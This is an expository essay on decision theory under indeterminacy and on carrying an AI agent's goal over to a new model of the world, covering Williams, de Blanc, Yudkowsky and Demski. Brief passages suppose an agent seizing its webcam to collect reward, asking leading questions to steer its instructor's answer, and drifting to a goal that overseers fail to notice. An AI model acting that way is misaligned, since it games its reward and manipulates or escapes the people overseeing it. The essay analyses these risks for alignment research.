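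His main example uses the Cabinet, an imaginary machine from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. A man called Alpha walks in, and someone we call Omega later walks out. The machine disrupts Alpha's mind and body just enough that no fact settles whether Omega is Alpha. Alpha cares only about himself. Before he goes in, a broker offers him a deal in which he pays about $100 now and Omega receives thousands. If he refuses, he can spend the money on a party.

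In Williams's figures, a life that ends at the Cabinet is worth −100. Further years of life add 100, riches add another 100, and the party adds 10.

| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Reject | +10 | −90 |

Suppose first that Alpha faces a different machine, which has a 50 per cent chance of leaving him unharmed and otherwise destroys him and builds somebody new. His expected utility is then 0 if he invests and −40 if he doesn't, so he should invest.

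In the original Cabinet case, Alpha has no chances to assign to the columns. Williams instead has each sharpening generate a belief-desire pair, which consists of a probability function and a utility function. On the sharpening where Alpha is Omega, Alpha should be certain that he will survive, and Omega's money is valuable to him. On the other sharpening, he should be certain that he won't survive, and the money is worth nothing to him. Williams represents Alpha's state of mind by the set of both pairs. The pairs can also include ordinary uncertainty. If Alpha were only half sure that he was going into the Cabinet, his credence in surviving would be 1 on one sharpening and 0.5 on the other.

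Alpha now needs a rule for acting on the set. One such rule, Caprice, permits an act if and only if it has the highest expected utility on at least one of the pairs. Investing is best on one of Alpha's pairs and rejecting is best on the other, so Caprice permits both. Williams takes the name from Brian Weatherson. Weatherson's *Decision making with imprecise probabilities* argues that earlier rules for agents with sets of probabilities were incoherent and proposes a more modest one. Weirich (2021) defends a similarly permissive principle in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*.

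Under Williams's second rule, Randomize, Alpha should choose at random, giving each act a probability equal to the share of sharpenings on which it is best. If the shares are equal, about half of a large group of duplicates of Alpha would invest.

Williams argues by elimination for exploring a theory on which people in identical situations do different things. If Alpha rejected every offer, however large the prize, he would be treating indeterminate survival as death, and if he accepted every offer, he would be treating it as survival. He might instead accept only offers above a certain size, but Williams thinks this makes sense only if Alpha's doubt is ordinary ignorance or if truth comes in degrees. The remaining option is for Alpha to choose inconstantly. Williams says he is not trying to prove the theory.

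### Elga's objection

Choices that are each permissible can add up to a mistake. Suppose Alpha invests, and the broker then offers him half his money back to cancel the contract. Compared with keeping the contract, cancelling is worth +5 if Alpha is Omega and −95 if he isn't. Caprice allows him to cancel because cancelling is better on the second sharpening, where he is Omega. But if he cancels, he ends up 5 worse off on both sharpenings than if he had rejected the deal at the start.

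Williams responds by applying his rules to whole courses of action. When Alpha acts, he rules out every sharpening on which the act was not best, and his later acts must be best on at least one that remains, so once he has invested, he can no longer cancel. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, considers a related problem about ordinary evidence and uses a variant of the Dutch book argument to reach a more radical conclusion, that perfectly rational agents always have precise probabilities.

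Adam Elga also raised a puzzle about Williams's theory directly. The broker now offers Alpha a few dollars, worth 1 unit of utility, to wait five minutes before deciding. Alpha should surely agree, since he keeps both options and gains money. But he knows he will then choose at random. If he is Omega, delaying is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 56, less than the 100 he would get by investing now. If he is not Omega, delaying is worth −94, worse than the −90 he would get by rejecting now. Delaying is not the best option on either sharpening, so Caprice forbids it.

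Williams calls his boldest reply "mind-making". Suppose it is indeterminate what Alpha ought to believe about his survival, and therefore indeterminate which later choice would be rational. People who plan ahead normally assume they will still be rational later. On the sharpening where Alpha is Omega, the rational later choice is to invest, so delaying is worth 101. On the other sharpening, the rational later choice is to reject, so delaying is worth −89. Both are better than anything he could get by deciding now. After the five minutes, Alpha has to make up his mind. In doing so, he forms a real but arbitrary belief about whether he is Omega, and he acts on it from then on.

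This reply requires Alpha to be certain, on each sharpening, of a choice that he knows has only a 50 per cent chance of happening. Williams accepts this, but he also describes a less committal reply, in which each sharpening comes with a plan covering every situation Alpha might face, and every plan begins with taking the money and waiting.

Neither reply helps if the broker pays Alpha to decide by a fair coin flip. The expected utilities are again 56 and −94, and no assumption about Alpha's rationality affects how the coin lands. Alpha may therefore choose at random between investing and rejecting, but he may not use a coin to decide, even though the chances are identical. Williams finds this puzzling but sees no argument that it is wrong. The distinction is certainly awkward for a computer program, because if its random choices come from a random number generator, it is hard to say whether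 the program is choosing or flipping a coin.

Sarah Moss proposes an alternative without random choice, in which an agent whose credences form a set can identify with one precise member and act on it, much as someone in a moral dilemma takes one side. The set does not determine which member the agent identifies with. If Alpha sides with the sharpening on which he survives, and expects to keep doing so, he can take the broker's money, wait, and invest.

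Bradley, in *A counterexample to three imprecise decision theories*, objects that the rules proposed by Moss, Susanna Rinard and Rohan Sud struggle to justify ambiguity aversion in choices spread over time. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for gambles with known odds over gambles with unknown odds, and it was one reason for representing doubt by a set of probabilities. Rinard answers Elga in *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities*. Williams reads her theory as implying that it is indeterminate what someone in Alpha's position should do. That may be true, but Alpha still has to give the broker an answer.

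### Whether to split the plant

On each sharpening, the best act is to make only the mineral that counts. Splitting the plant between the two minerals is worth 6 on both sharpenings but is not the best act on either, so Caprice forbids it.

Williams draws the same conclusion about a patient on the borderline between life and death. A doctor can give an excellent but expensive treatment, a mediocre but cheap one, or none. If the doctor were merely unsure whether the patient was alive, the mediocre treatment might be a sensible compromise. But when it is indeterminate whether the patient is alive, Williams rules out the mediocre treatment because it isn't the best option for either a living patient or a dead one.

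He defends such verdicts by appealing to what he calls immunity from neutral criticism. Anyone who criticises the agent for making only jadeite has to assume that only nephrite counts, and no fact supports that assumption. A critic of the split plant needs no assumption about which mineral counts, because whichever one does, a plant devoted to it would have made four more units of it.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because a neutral critic could say the same about the rescuer who blocks neither mineshaft, and that rescuer is right to compromise. The cases differ because the miners are in one particular shaft, whereas in the open version no fact makes either mineral the wrong one.

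The verdict is harder to accept when splitting production would lose very little. In *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, Williams adds that agents should prefer an act that is determinately right to one that is only indeterminately right. Suppose Alpha can pay for some goods either with his own labour before he enters the Cabinet or with Omega's labour afterwards. He should do the work himself, since this is acceptable whoever Omega is. By the same reasoning, if the jade plant could make ten units of both minerals, the agent should make both, because doing so would tie for best on both sharpenings. But if the plant could make only 9.9 units of each, splitting would be best on neither, so Caprice would forbid it. It is hard to believe that losing a tenth of a unit of each mineral could make a required act forbidden.

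Williams might resist applying his rules to jade. He says indeterminacy may call for different attitudes in different cases, and a good argument about personal identity may not carry over to other subjects.

Some other rules for acting on a set of probabilities permit compromise. Under maximality, as *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* defines it, an agent may choose any act unless some alternative is better on every member of the set. No single alternative beats splitting on both sharpenings, so maximality allows it. Maximin requires the act with the best worst outcome, which is splitting, because it guarantees 6 while making one mineral could be worth 0. The philosopher Isaac Levi's rule also compares worst outcomes, but only among acts that are best on some member of the set, so it excludes splitting, which is not best on either sharpening.

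| Rule | Make one mineral only | Split the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Average at even credence | Forbidden | Required |
| Caprice | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Levi's rule | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Maximality | Allowed | Allowed |
| Maximin | Forbidden | Required |

Maximin is too cautious to be a general solution. It would have Alpha reject the broker's deal even if Omega stood to become the richest person alive, because −90 is a better worst case than −100. It also has to compare a 6 on one sharpening with a 0 on another, so it needs a common scale, which candidate goals may lack. Caprice compares acts only within a sharpening. An agent torn between making jade and protecting the mountain it comes from could therefore use Caprice without deciding how much of the mountain a unit of jade is worth.

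Whether Caprice forbids splitting also depends on which sharpenings are admissible. On the ordinary modern reading, either mineral counts. If we add this reading as a third sharpening, it values making one mineral at 10 and splitting at 12, so Caprice permits splitting. If the three sharpenings have equal shares, Randomize would then give splitting a one-third chance.

The jade order excluded this reading, but a real order would seldom be so clear. The instructor's belief that jade was a single mineral might be part of what the order meant, or it might just be a mistake about jade, like a mistake about where it comes from. The agent has to decide which before it knows whether it may compromise, and Caprice doesn't help it decide.

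### Small sweetenings

An agent that averages is very sensitive to small improvements in its options. Suppose the plant cannot be split between the two minerals, and the agent gives equal credence to each interpretation of its goal. Ten units of jadeite and ten units of nephrite then each have an expected value of 5. If the plant can make one more unit of nephrite, the expected value of nephrite rises to 5.5 and the agent has to choose it. Caprice still allows either mineral, because eleven units of nephrite are worth nothing if only jadeite counts.

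The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that many hard choices are insensitive to small improvements. Williams illustrates her point with someone deciding whether to give a box of goods to an arts charity or a charity for the homeless. Making one of the gifts slightly larger doesn't usually end the indecision. By contrast, someone who doesn't care whether to donate by Visa or Mastercard will choose Visa as soon as Visa offers to add 0.5 per cent.

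Williams explains the difference by supposing that no fact settles how much artistic value matters compared with relief from suffering. In his example, the gift would do 20 units of good for the arts or 25 for homeless people, and the weight on the arts can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6.

| Gift | Value if the arts have a weight of 0.4 | Value if the arts have a weight of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| To the arts charity | 8 | 12 |
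| To the homeless charity | 15 | 10 |
| To the arts charity, with a bonus of 1 | 9 | 13 |

The homeless charity is better in the first column and the arts charity is better in the second, with or without the bonus.

The argument counts against representing this sort of indecision by a single precise credence. It is less effective against epistemicism, since an epistemicist could also represent ignorance of a sharp boundary by a set of credences. The intuition also may not extend to jade, because someone who sees no reason to prefer either of two minerals might well take the extra unit.

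Miriam Schoenfield's variant is also a problem for Williams. Suppose a fair coin has secretly determined which of two buttons sends the box to the arts charity and which to the homeless charity, and pressing the left button adds a bonus of 1. With a weight of 0.4, the left button has an expected value of 12.5 and the right 11.5. With a weight of 0.6, the values are 12 and 11. The left button is better on every sharpening, so Caprice requires the person to press it. Schoenfield argues that even this kind of bonus doesn't settle a hard choice, and Williams has to disagree.

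### What a reply from the instructor is worth

In the open version, the instructor has not already chosen a mineral, so a reply such as "Oh, let's say nephrite" can only stipulate a meaning.

Stipulating what a word means is different from changing what somebody cares about. Williams points out that we can change the status of the sentence "Harry is bald" by changing what its words mean, but to change Harry we have to do something to his head. Similarly, Alpha would be no more likely to enjoy Omega's money if he decided to use "same person" more broadly. How useful a stipulation is to the jade agent therefore depends on whether its goal was ever about what the instructor would say.

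If the goal is to make whatever the instructor will stipulate, the agent's uncertainty is about a future event, and asking resolves it. The agent gives up one unit by waiting for the reply, then makes the mineral the instructor names, for a payoff of 9.

Suppose the goal is to make whatever "jade" meant in the original order, and the reply is arbitrary. On the sharpening where only jadeite counts, the instructor is as likely to say "nephrite" as "jadeite". An agent that follows the reply can therefore expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 − 1 = 4. The other sharpening gives the same figure, which is less than the 6 from splitting the plant. Caprice forbids asking and following the reply for the same reason it forbids Alpha's coin. On either sharpening, the agent could have had 10 by making the mineral that counts straight away.

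An agent that is unsure which kind of goal it has, and is willing to average over the possibilities, should ask the instructor when it is confident enough that the instructor's word is final. If its credence in this is *q*, asking and following the reply has an expected value of 9*q* + 4(1 − *q*) = 4 + 5*q*, which is more than 6 when *q* is above 0.4.

Asking is probably worthwhile for most real orders, because a customer can usually amend an order after placing it. The answer "let's say nephrite" then works as a new order, and the meaning of the old one no longer matters. This also gives the agent a reason to defer to an instructor who knows nothing that it doesn't.

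However, if the goal depends on what the instructor later stipulates, the agent again has an incentive to ask a leading question. The earlier remedies were to treat the reply as evidence of what the instructor already meant, or to fix the goal when the order was given. Here there was no earlier meaning, so either remedy would make even an honest reply useless.

If a designer specifies that only the answer to a neutral question counts, someone still has to decide which order of mentioning the options is neutral. An instructor with no preference between two minerals may repeat whichever one the agent mentions first.

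## Carrying a goal over to a new model of the world

When the agent in the jade order learned that "jade" covered two minerals, the rest of its model of the world stayed the same. But a new theory can replace most of an agent's ontology at once. An agent's ontology is the set of objects and properties it uses to model the world. If the goal concept belonged to the old ontology, the agent has to reattach it to items in the new one, a step called rebinding.

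### Looking for diamonds inside a program

The usual test case is the diamond maximizer, an agent meant to fill the universe with diamond. Its goal looks easy to define, because a carbon atom counts as diamond if it has covalent bonds with four other carbon atoms, and the agent only has to add up such atoms. The agent is also assumed to have unlimited computing power, so any remaining difficulty comes from the goal.

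AIXI is a theoretical agent designed by Marcus Hutter. It considers every computer program that takes in the agent's actions and predicts what the agent's sensors and reward channel will register. It relies most on the simplest programs that have predicted correctly so far, and it takes the actions that they predict will bring the most reward. To make AIXI a diamond maximizer, a designer would have to replace the reward with a count of diamonds taken from inside the programs.

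The designer knows how to read only a program's output, such as the predicted signal from a webcam. A program might contain a detailed model of every atom nearby, but the designer has no general rule for identifying which of its internal numbers stand for carbon. A program could even predict the signal accurately by simulating another universe where an advanced civilisation predicts it. To count diamonds with that program, the designer would have to find the civilisation, decode its members' thoughts, and look for their concept of diamond.

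Rewarding the agent for webcam pictures of diamonds would not help, because it could take control of the webcam. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) objects to reward signals in general for this reason.

A designer could instead restrict the agent to hypotheses in a language that people can read, with explicit objects and causes. The utility function could then search each hypothesis for things bound to four others of the same kind, or for whatever causes pictures of diamonds, but the restriction can exclude the true hypothesis.

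### The agent that believes only in atoms

Suppose the designers know about atoms but not about nuclei, and build an agent that considers only simulations of classical, indivisible atoms. Each simulated atom has a number for its element, which is 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it is bound to. The utility function counts the atoms numbered 6 whose lists contain exactly four other atoms numbered 6.

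The agent then sees experiments that reveal nuclei and quantum effects. A person would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus of six protons and some neutrons, surrounded by electrons, and would still want diamonds. But this agent has no hypothesis in which atoms have parts. Its simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating nuclear and quantum physics and sending the results to the webcam. The agent will therefore try to maximise the diamond in the world outside that computer, and will no longer count the diamonds its designers had in mind. It is hard to guess what it would do.

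A different agent would behave in exactly the same way. Suppose it accepts that the world may be made of quarks, but its utility function gives every such world the same value, c. Its expected utility is

EU(act) = P(quarks) × c + P(indivisible atoms) × (expected diamond if atoms are indivisible)

The first term is the same for every act, as long as the agent cannot change what the world is made of. Suppose the agent is 99.9999 per cent sure that the world is made of quarks. One act would make a billion tonnes of diamond if it is, and none if atoms are indivisible. Another would make a single gram, and only if atoms are indivisible. The agent prefers the second act. Leaving quark worlds out of an agent's hypotheses therefore has the same effect as making it care only about worlds with indivisible carbon atoms.

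Today's designers know about nuclei and would not make this particular mistake. But physicists have worked with quantum fields for only about a century, and something else may underlie them. An agent could also change its ontology without any new physics, by finding a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

### De Blanc's map

De Blanc proposes building a map between the old ontology and the new one and using it to transfer the utility function. He works with finite-state models, which have a fixed number of hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action x, and the model moves from its current state to the next with probabilities given by that action's table, Tˣ. The model then produces a sensor reading, and another table, A, gives the probability of each reading in the new state.

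Call the old model O₀ and the new one O₁. The map φ assigns each new state a probability distribution over the old states. If U is the old utility function, the new one gives a new state s the value

U′(s) = Σ_o φ(o | s) × U(o)

where o ranges over the old states. This is an average of the old utilities, weighted by how strongly the map identifies s with each old state.

De Blanc requires φ to depend on the models' structure and not on how their states are labelled. If the models are nearly identical apart from their labels, φ should come close to a simple relabelling. He also introduces a map in the other direction, which he calls φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. With both maps, the agent can use either model to approximate the other. For example, to predict the result of an action in the new model, the agent can translate the new model's state into the old model, apply the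 action there, and translate the result back.

De Blanc measures errors in these imitations by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P × log(P/Q)

where P is what a model itself predicts and Q is the translated prediction. The divergence is zero if the two agree exactly and infinite if Q rules out something that P allows. The agent chooses the pair of maps that minimises

Σ_x D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ_x D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

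Each D is the sum of the divergences for all the states in a table. The first two terms measure how badly the old model reproduces the new one's movements and sensor readings, and the last two measure the reverse.

### A corridor with an extra square

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it stays put if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so that square has a utility of 1 and the others have 0. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

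De Blanc's program started from random maps, improved them in small steps, and kept the best result of ten runs. The table shows the resulting map and the utilities it produces for the original goal. The last column shows the utilities for a different goal, which is to stand on the third of the four old squares.

| New square | Old square it maps to | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was old square 3 |
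|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With the original goal, the agent goes to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

The imitation is imperfect because four squares cannot behave exactly like five. Suppose the agent is on the middle square and moves right. The new model predicts square 4. In translation, the agent starts on old square 2 with probability 0.503 and otherwise on old square 3, then moves to old square 3 or 4 respectively. The reverse map takes old square 3 to new square 4 with probability 0.715, and it takes old square 4 to new square 5. The translated prediction therefore gives new square 4 a probability of only 0.503 × 0.715, or about 0.36.

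The last column shows what the procedure does when it is unclear what the goal refers to. The middle square corresponds to old squares 2 and 3 about equally, so it gets about half the value of old square 3. The empirical account of uncertainty uses the same arithmetic, so if a map counted each of jadeite and nephrite as half "jade", the agent would split its plant between them.

However, the halves in the map measure how well two models fit together, so learning more about what the instructor meant would not change them. Once the agent has translated its goal, it behaves like the agent with the sealed coin, which compromises but has no reason to investigate or ask. De Blanc offers the procedure as a way of translating goals, but it also commits the agent to one form of hedging, which Caprice would forbid in the jade case.

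### Limits of the map

De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and hopes that others will improve on it. It covers only finite-state models, and doesn't handle continuous models or models whose time steps differ in length. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and available actions stay the same, and takes too much computation for large ontologies.

In a LessWrong discussion of Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, one commenter thought it was premature to look for an algorithm because upgrading an ontology raises so many hard philosophical problems. Another asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which changes if its two distributions are swapped.

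The second question has a partial answer. The divergence is infinite if a translated prediction rules out something the model itself predicts. If each of the four old squares mapped to a single new square, at least one of the five new squares would never appear in a translated prediction, so the reverse map has to spread some old squares over several new ones. A measure without this penalty might accept maps that spread the old squares less. The choice of measure therefore affects how much the agent averages, and de Blanc gives no argument that his choice reflects what the agent or its designers want.

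Repeated translation can also blur a goal. Suppose the agent whose goal was old square 3 decides that the corridor had only four squares after all, and translates its goal back with the reverse map. Old square 3 is now worth 0.856 and old square 2 is worth 0.134. The agent could avoid this by keeping its original utility function and translating from it each time, but after several changes of theory, the original ontology may be hard to match with the latest one.

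Small errors in translating a goal may be more dangerous than large ones. If a translation scrambled the goal completely, people would have a good chance of noticing that the agent was pursuing something bizarre. They might not notice the change if the new goal closely resembled the old one.

The procedure also cannot choose between new states that behave alike, because the score depends only on predictions. If jadeite and nephrite had the same effects on everything in the model, swapping them in the maps would leave the score unchanged, even if the goal was about only one of them.

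Finally, the procedure always returns its best map, even if no good one exists. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, treats as an open question whether two models that make identical predictions must have concepts that translate into each other. It describes Wentworth and Lorell's work on "natural latents" as a first answer, because that work gives conditions under which the hidden variables of two such models must be translatable, even if the conditions hold only approximately. The work does not yet cover the usual case of ontology change, where an agent adopts a new model because it predicts better than the old one.

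### Whether an agent would ever need a map

An agent with a fixed prior never abandons its ontology. If its prior and its utility function use the same ontology, surprising evidence only moves probability between its hypotheses. If none of them fits well, the agent becomes more and more confused, or it models the new phenomena using its old ontology. Its utility function still applies in every case. The classical-atoms agent, for example, would never look for a map from its old ontology to a new one.

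De Blanc's paper contains a partial reply. He expects that, in practice, an agent would have a probability distribution over many ontologies. The designers would write a utility function for one they understood and translate it into all the others before switching the agent on. The agent would then never face a crisis, because it would already have a utility for every state it could come to believe in. This works only for ontologies the designers included. If every ontology on their list described a world of indivisible atoms, the agent would still end up believing in the giant atomic computer.

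### Rescuing the utility function

De Blanc's procedure assumes that an agent should carry its goal over to the new ontology. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, by Yudkowsky, argues for that assumption. The title alludes to "saving the phenomena", the rule that a new scientific theory must account for familiar observations. Astronomers who put the Sun at the centre still had to explain why it seems to rise every morning. Yudkowsky similarly proposes that if X turns out to consist of Y, then by default people should value Y as they valued X.

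Yudkowsky's example is a species that values warmth in the outside world for its own sake, whether or not anybody feels it. Scientists then prove that heat is the disordered kinetic energy of particles. When they imagine particles bumping into each other, members of the species feel none of their usual affection for warmth. Some despair, concluding that heat does not exist. He thinks they should instead conclude that the moving particles are heat and that warm water contains as much of it as ever, and should learn to feel about the particles as they felt about warmth.

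Arbital points out that the despairing members have added a claim about values to the science. The scientists have shown that heat is not a basic ingredient of the universe, and the members assume that only a basic ingredient could be worth caring about. The classical-atoms agent has the equivalent assumption about diamond built into it.

If the agent followed Yudkowsky's rule, nuclei with six protons would take the place of carbon atoms in its goal, although the rule leaves borderline cases such as carbon-14 for later. The rule also assumes that the agent knows what carbon atoms consist of. An agent with only an unreadable predictive program would first need a way to find this out, so the rule does not replace a map like de Blanc's.

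Inheritance is less straightforward when an old concept covered two different things. Suppose the species had valued the heat of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as a single quality, "warmth", and then discovered that they were physically different. By default, both kinds of heat would inherit the value of warmth. But if the discovery also changed how the species felt about one of them, it would be less obvious what should inherit that value. In the jade case, the default would count both minerals, which would be wrong for an instructor who insisted on one.

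Sometimes it is better to return to what a goal was based on than to translate the goal into the new model. Suppose the species had believed that heat is a fluid called caloric, and had come to believe that this fluid made warmth valuable. Yudkowsky suggests that, after learning that there is no such fluid, the species would do better to discard the belief about caloric and return to its original feelings about warmth than to look for the nearest thing to caloric, perhaps electricity.

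Yudkowsky leaves open which beliefs to discard. In another of his examples, Alice believes in private property and starts to worry about it when she realises that her body constantly exchanges atoms with the atmosphere. Her belief did not depend on a factual mistake, so she could keep it and adapt it to a world of atoms, or she could start again from her feelings about ownership and reward. Discarding every principle that people reached through a factual mistake would also mean giving up some that they still want. Yudkowsky notes that Christian beliefs about souls helped produce opposition to slavery, and people who no longer hold those beliefs still oppose it.

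He also admits that consistency alone does not require a rescue. An agent that has stopped caring about warmth is consistent, and so is one that values moving particles. Neither wants to become the other. His argument is meant for someone who is still confused, and it appeals to the intuition that ending up valuing nothing would not be sensible. This may persuade people, whose values are rarely settled. It would not affect the classical-atoms agent, which has a definite utility function and is not confused about it. Designers who want an agent to follow the rule therefore have to build it in from the start.

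### Preferences about events

Abram Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, questions whether goals need a base level of description. He opposes a view he calls "reductive utility", which holds that each possible world is a complete physical configuration and that a utility function is a computable function of such worlds. On this view, if the world is made of quarks and the agent cares about beauty, the function must include a way to detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks. A new theory of what quarks are made of would require a new function.

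Demski prefers a framework that Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s. It starts from propositions, which Demski calls events, such as "it is raining", "there is a diamond in the box" and "I open the box". Joining two of them with "and" or "or", or negating one, gives another proposition. Each has a probability and a desirability, which is how good it would be to learn that it was true. If X and Y cannot both be true, then

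U(X or Y) = [P(X) × U(X) + P(Y) × U(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)]

For example, suppose a diamond in the box has a desirability of 10 and a probability of 0.3, and a piece of chalk has a desirability of 0 and a probability of 0.1. The proposition that the box holds one or the other has a desirability of (0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 0) / 0.4 = 7.5.

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* compares the Jeffrey–Bolker framework with Leonard Savage's, which separates states of the world from the agent's acts. Savage's theory requires the agent to rank every pairing of states with consequences, including absurd ones such as a nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, the agent needs preferences only about propositions it considers possible. This framework also has no complete worlds, because the agent can always make a proposition more specific.

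On Demski's view, diamonds and quarks have equal standing, because the agent infers both from experience. An agent that values "there is a diamond in the box" can learn nuclear physics by adding propositions about nuclei and linking them by probabilities to its propositions about diamonds. It still values the original proposition, so it doesn't have to redefine its goal in terms of nuclei.

But something still has to connect that proposition to actual diamonds. Here the agent's probabilities do this, including the probability it gives to a diamond being present when a stone scratches glass or a sparkle appears on a webcam. An agent that treated the webcam as conclusive would be as easy to fool as one rewarded for pictures of diamonds. The rule that fixes what "diamond" refers to is now part of the agent's prior, and it is as hard to check there as the likelihoods that the empirical account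 needs.

### Objections to replacing the utility function

Demski also argues that some reasonable preferences cannot come from a computable function of worlds. In his example, an agent gets 10 for pressing a button on any day and −10 if it never presses it. A program that computed a world's utility by reading its history would run forever if the button was never pressed, because no finite stretch of history can show that it never will be. An agent that works with propositions can give "I never press the button" a probability and update it. For example, it could start with a probability of one half for never pressing the button and 2^−(t+1) for first pressing it on day t.

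| Days without a press | Probability of ever pressing the button | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |

The agent can do these sums every day without examining an infinite history, and it can raise its expected utility to 10 at any time by pressing the button.

In a review of the post, Vanessa Kosoy replies that the sums are easy only because of the probabilities Demski chose. Suppose instead that somebody picks a random computer program at the start, and that the button is pressed on day n if the program halts after n steps. Anyone can simulate this process day by day, but no algorithm can compute the probability that the button is ever pressed. Kosoy also doubts that agents need preferences of this sort.

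Kosoy agrees with Demski that ontology change is a real problem but thinks the Jeffrey–Bolker framework offers at best a hint of a solution. A full solution would have to specify the language of the propositions and how their desirabilities change with observation, and then prove that the resulting agent behaves well. Demski hopes to get much of this from logical induction, but Kosoy does not think he has shown that this works. She also argues that an agent can keep its utility function. Her own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, keeps it by replacing ordinary expected values with a more cautious kind, though she acknowledges that the theory has drawbacks. A utility function could also be about familiar objects such as people or diamonds, and physics would then supply only a more detailed account of how they change.

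Demski later conceded that he had set up a "false dichotomy" by combining several separate points. One can define utility on propositions without insisting on uncomputable preferences, and reject worlds made of quarks without giving up utility functions. His remaining point is that a goal does not have to be written in the vocabulary of fundamental physics. This is enough to avoid the classical-atoms agent's mistake.

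Philosophers have raised other objections to the framework. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* reports that Isaac Levi thought it made no sense for Jeffrey to give probabilities to an agent's own acts. It also reports the reply from James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz that deliberation often requires such probabilities. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* acknowledges a further problem, which is that an agent's preferences do not determine a unique set of probabilities without further assumptions. Two observers could therefore agree about everything the agent prefers but disagree about how likely it thinks a stone is to be jadeite.

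The averaging formula does not settle the most important question about an ambiguous goal, which is what counts as achieving it. Suppose that before an agent learns there are two minerals, it gives "the plant makes a batch of jade" a desirability of 10. It then adds the propositions "the plant makes a batch of jadeite" and "the plant makes a batch of nephrite", and considers them equally likely ways for the first to be true. If the desirability of jade stays at 10, those of jadeite and nephrite must average 10. They could be 10 and 10, in which case either mineral satisfies the goal, or 20 and 0, in which case only jadeite does.

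The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* notes that most decision theorists follow Jeffrey in allowing an agent to have incomplete preferences, as long as it could complete them coherently. The agent here could do so by counting both minerals, only jadeite, or only nephrite.

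## Which kind of uncertainty ontology identification involves

Suppose an agent that wants diamonds has learned nuclear physics and now models a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons. Nearly all carbon atoms on Earth have six or seven neutrons, but about one in a trillion has eight and is called carbon-14. The agent's goal dates from a model in which atoms had no parts, so it doesn't mention neutrons. Does a diamond made of carbon-14 count?

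### What could settle the carbon-14 question

The agent would learn from experiments that carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier and radioactive, and that half of any sample turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. An agent that wants there to be diamonds in a million years therefore has no reason to make them from carbon-14, whether or not it counts toward the goal.

An agent that wants as much diamond as possible by next year must still decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, and its old model may contain the answer. Suppose the old model recognised carbon by two tests, how a sample reacts and how much its atoms weigh. The tests had always agreed, but carbon-14 reacts like carbon and weighs about as much as nitrogen. The agent can check what the old program does when the tests conflict. Perhaps the program weighs a sample only if the reactions are inconclusive,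 in which case it classifies carbon-14 as carbon.

If the program has no rule for such conflicts, the agent can try to find out what its designers intended. But they may never have thought about the issue, and may not be disposed to favour either test.

| What the agent wants to know | What would settle it | Kind of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| How long a carbon-14 diamond lasts | Measuring its decay | Empirical |
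| Which atoms the designers meant, if they had a view | Asking them or reading their notes | Empirical |
| What the old program does when its tests conflict | Working through the program | Logical |
| Which test matters if the program and the designers both leave it open | No experiment or calculation | Semantic |

The last row probably never applies to carbon-14. Most people let chemists decide what carbon is, and chemists classify elements by their number of protons. Designers who heard about carbon-14 would probably say at once that it counts as carbon.

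Ontology identification can thus involve all three kinds of uncertainty, and the mix depends on the concept. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, similarly argues that the term covers several problems that need different methods. Some new theories only add detail, as when physicists found parts inside atoms. In other cases the context changes, as when pointing a finger is harmless in one culture and insulting in another. A goal can also turn out to refer to nothing, as when someone asks an agent to find a sister who doesn't exist.

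### Chimpanzees and persons

"Person" is harder than "carbon" because there is no science that everyone defers to for its meaning. Suppose an agent's goal is to protect persons, and its first model treats each mind as a single unit. It then learns that minds have parts, such as brain regions and particular abilities, and has to restate its goal in terms of those parts.

Chimpanzees can plan and show empathy, but they have a smaller frontal cortex than humans and don't use recursive language, in which phrases can contain other phrases. Even if the agent knows all of this for certain, two definitions of "person" could fit its old clear cases. One might require planning and empathy, while the other might also require recursive language. Both include typical adult humans and exclude stones, but the agent has to protect chimpanzees under the first definition and may ignore them under the second.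 An engineer who chose the first because it was easier to program would be deciding how much chimpanzees matter, perhaps without noticing.

Further thought could eliminate some definitions. For example, one that requires recursive language would also exclude a man who had lost his speech and grammar in a stroke, and most people who noticed this would reject the requirement. The agent could work out such consequences for itself, so part of its uncertainty is logical. However, people who have considered all the consequences may still disagree about chimpanzees.

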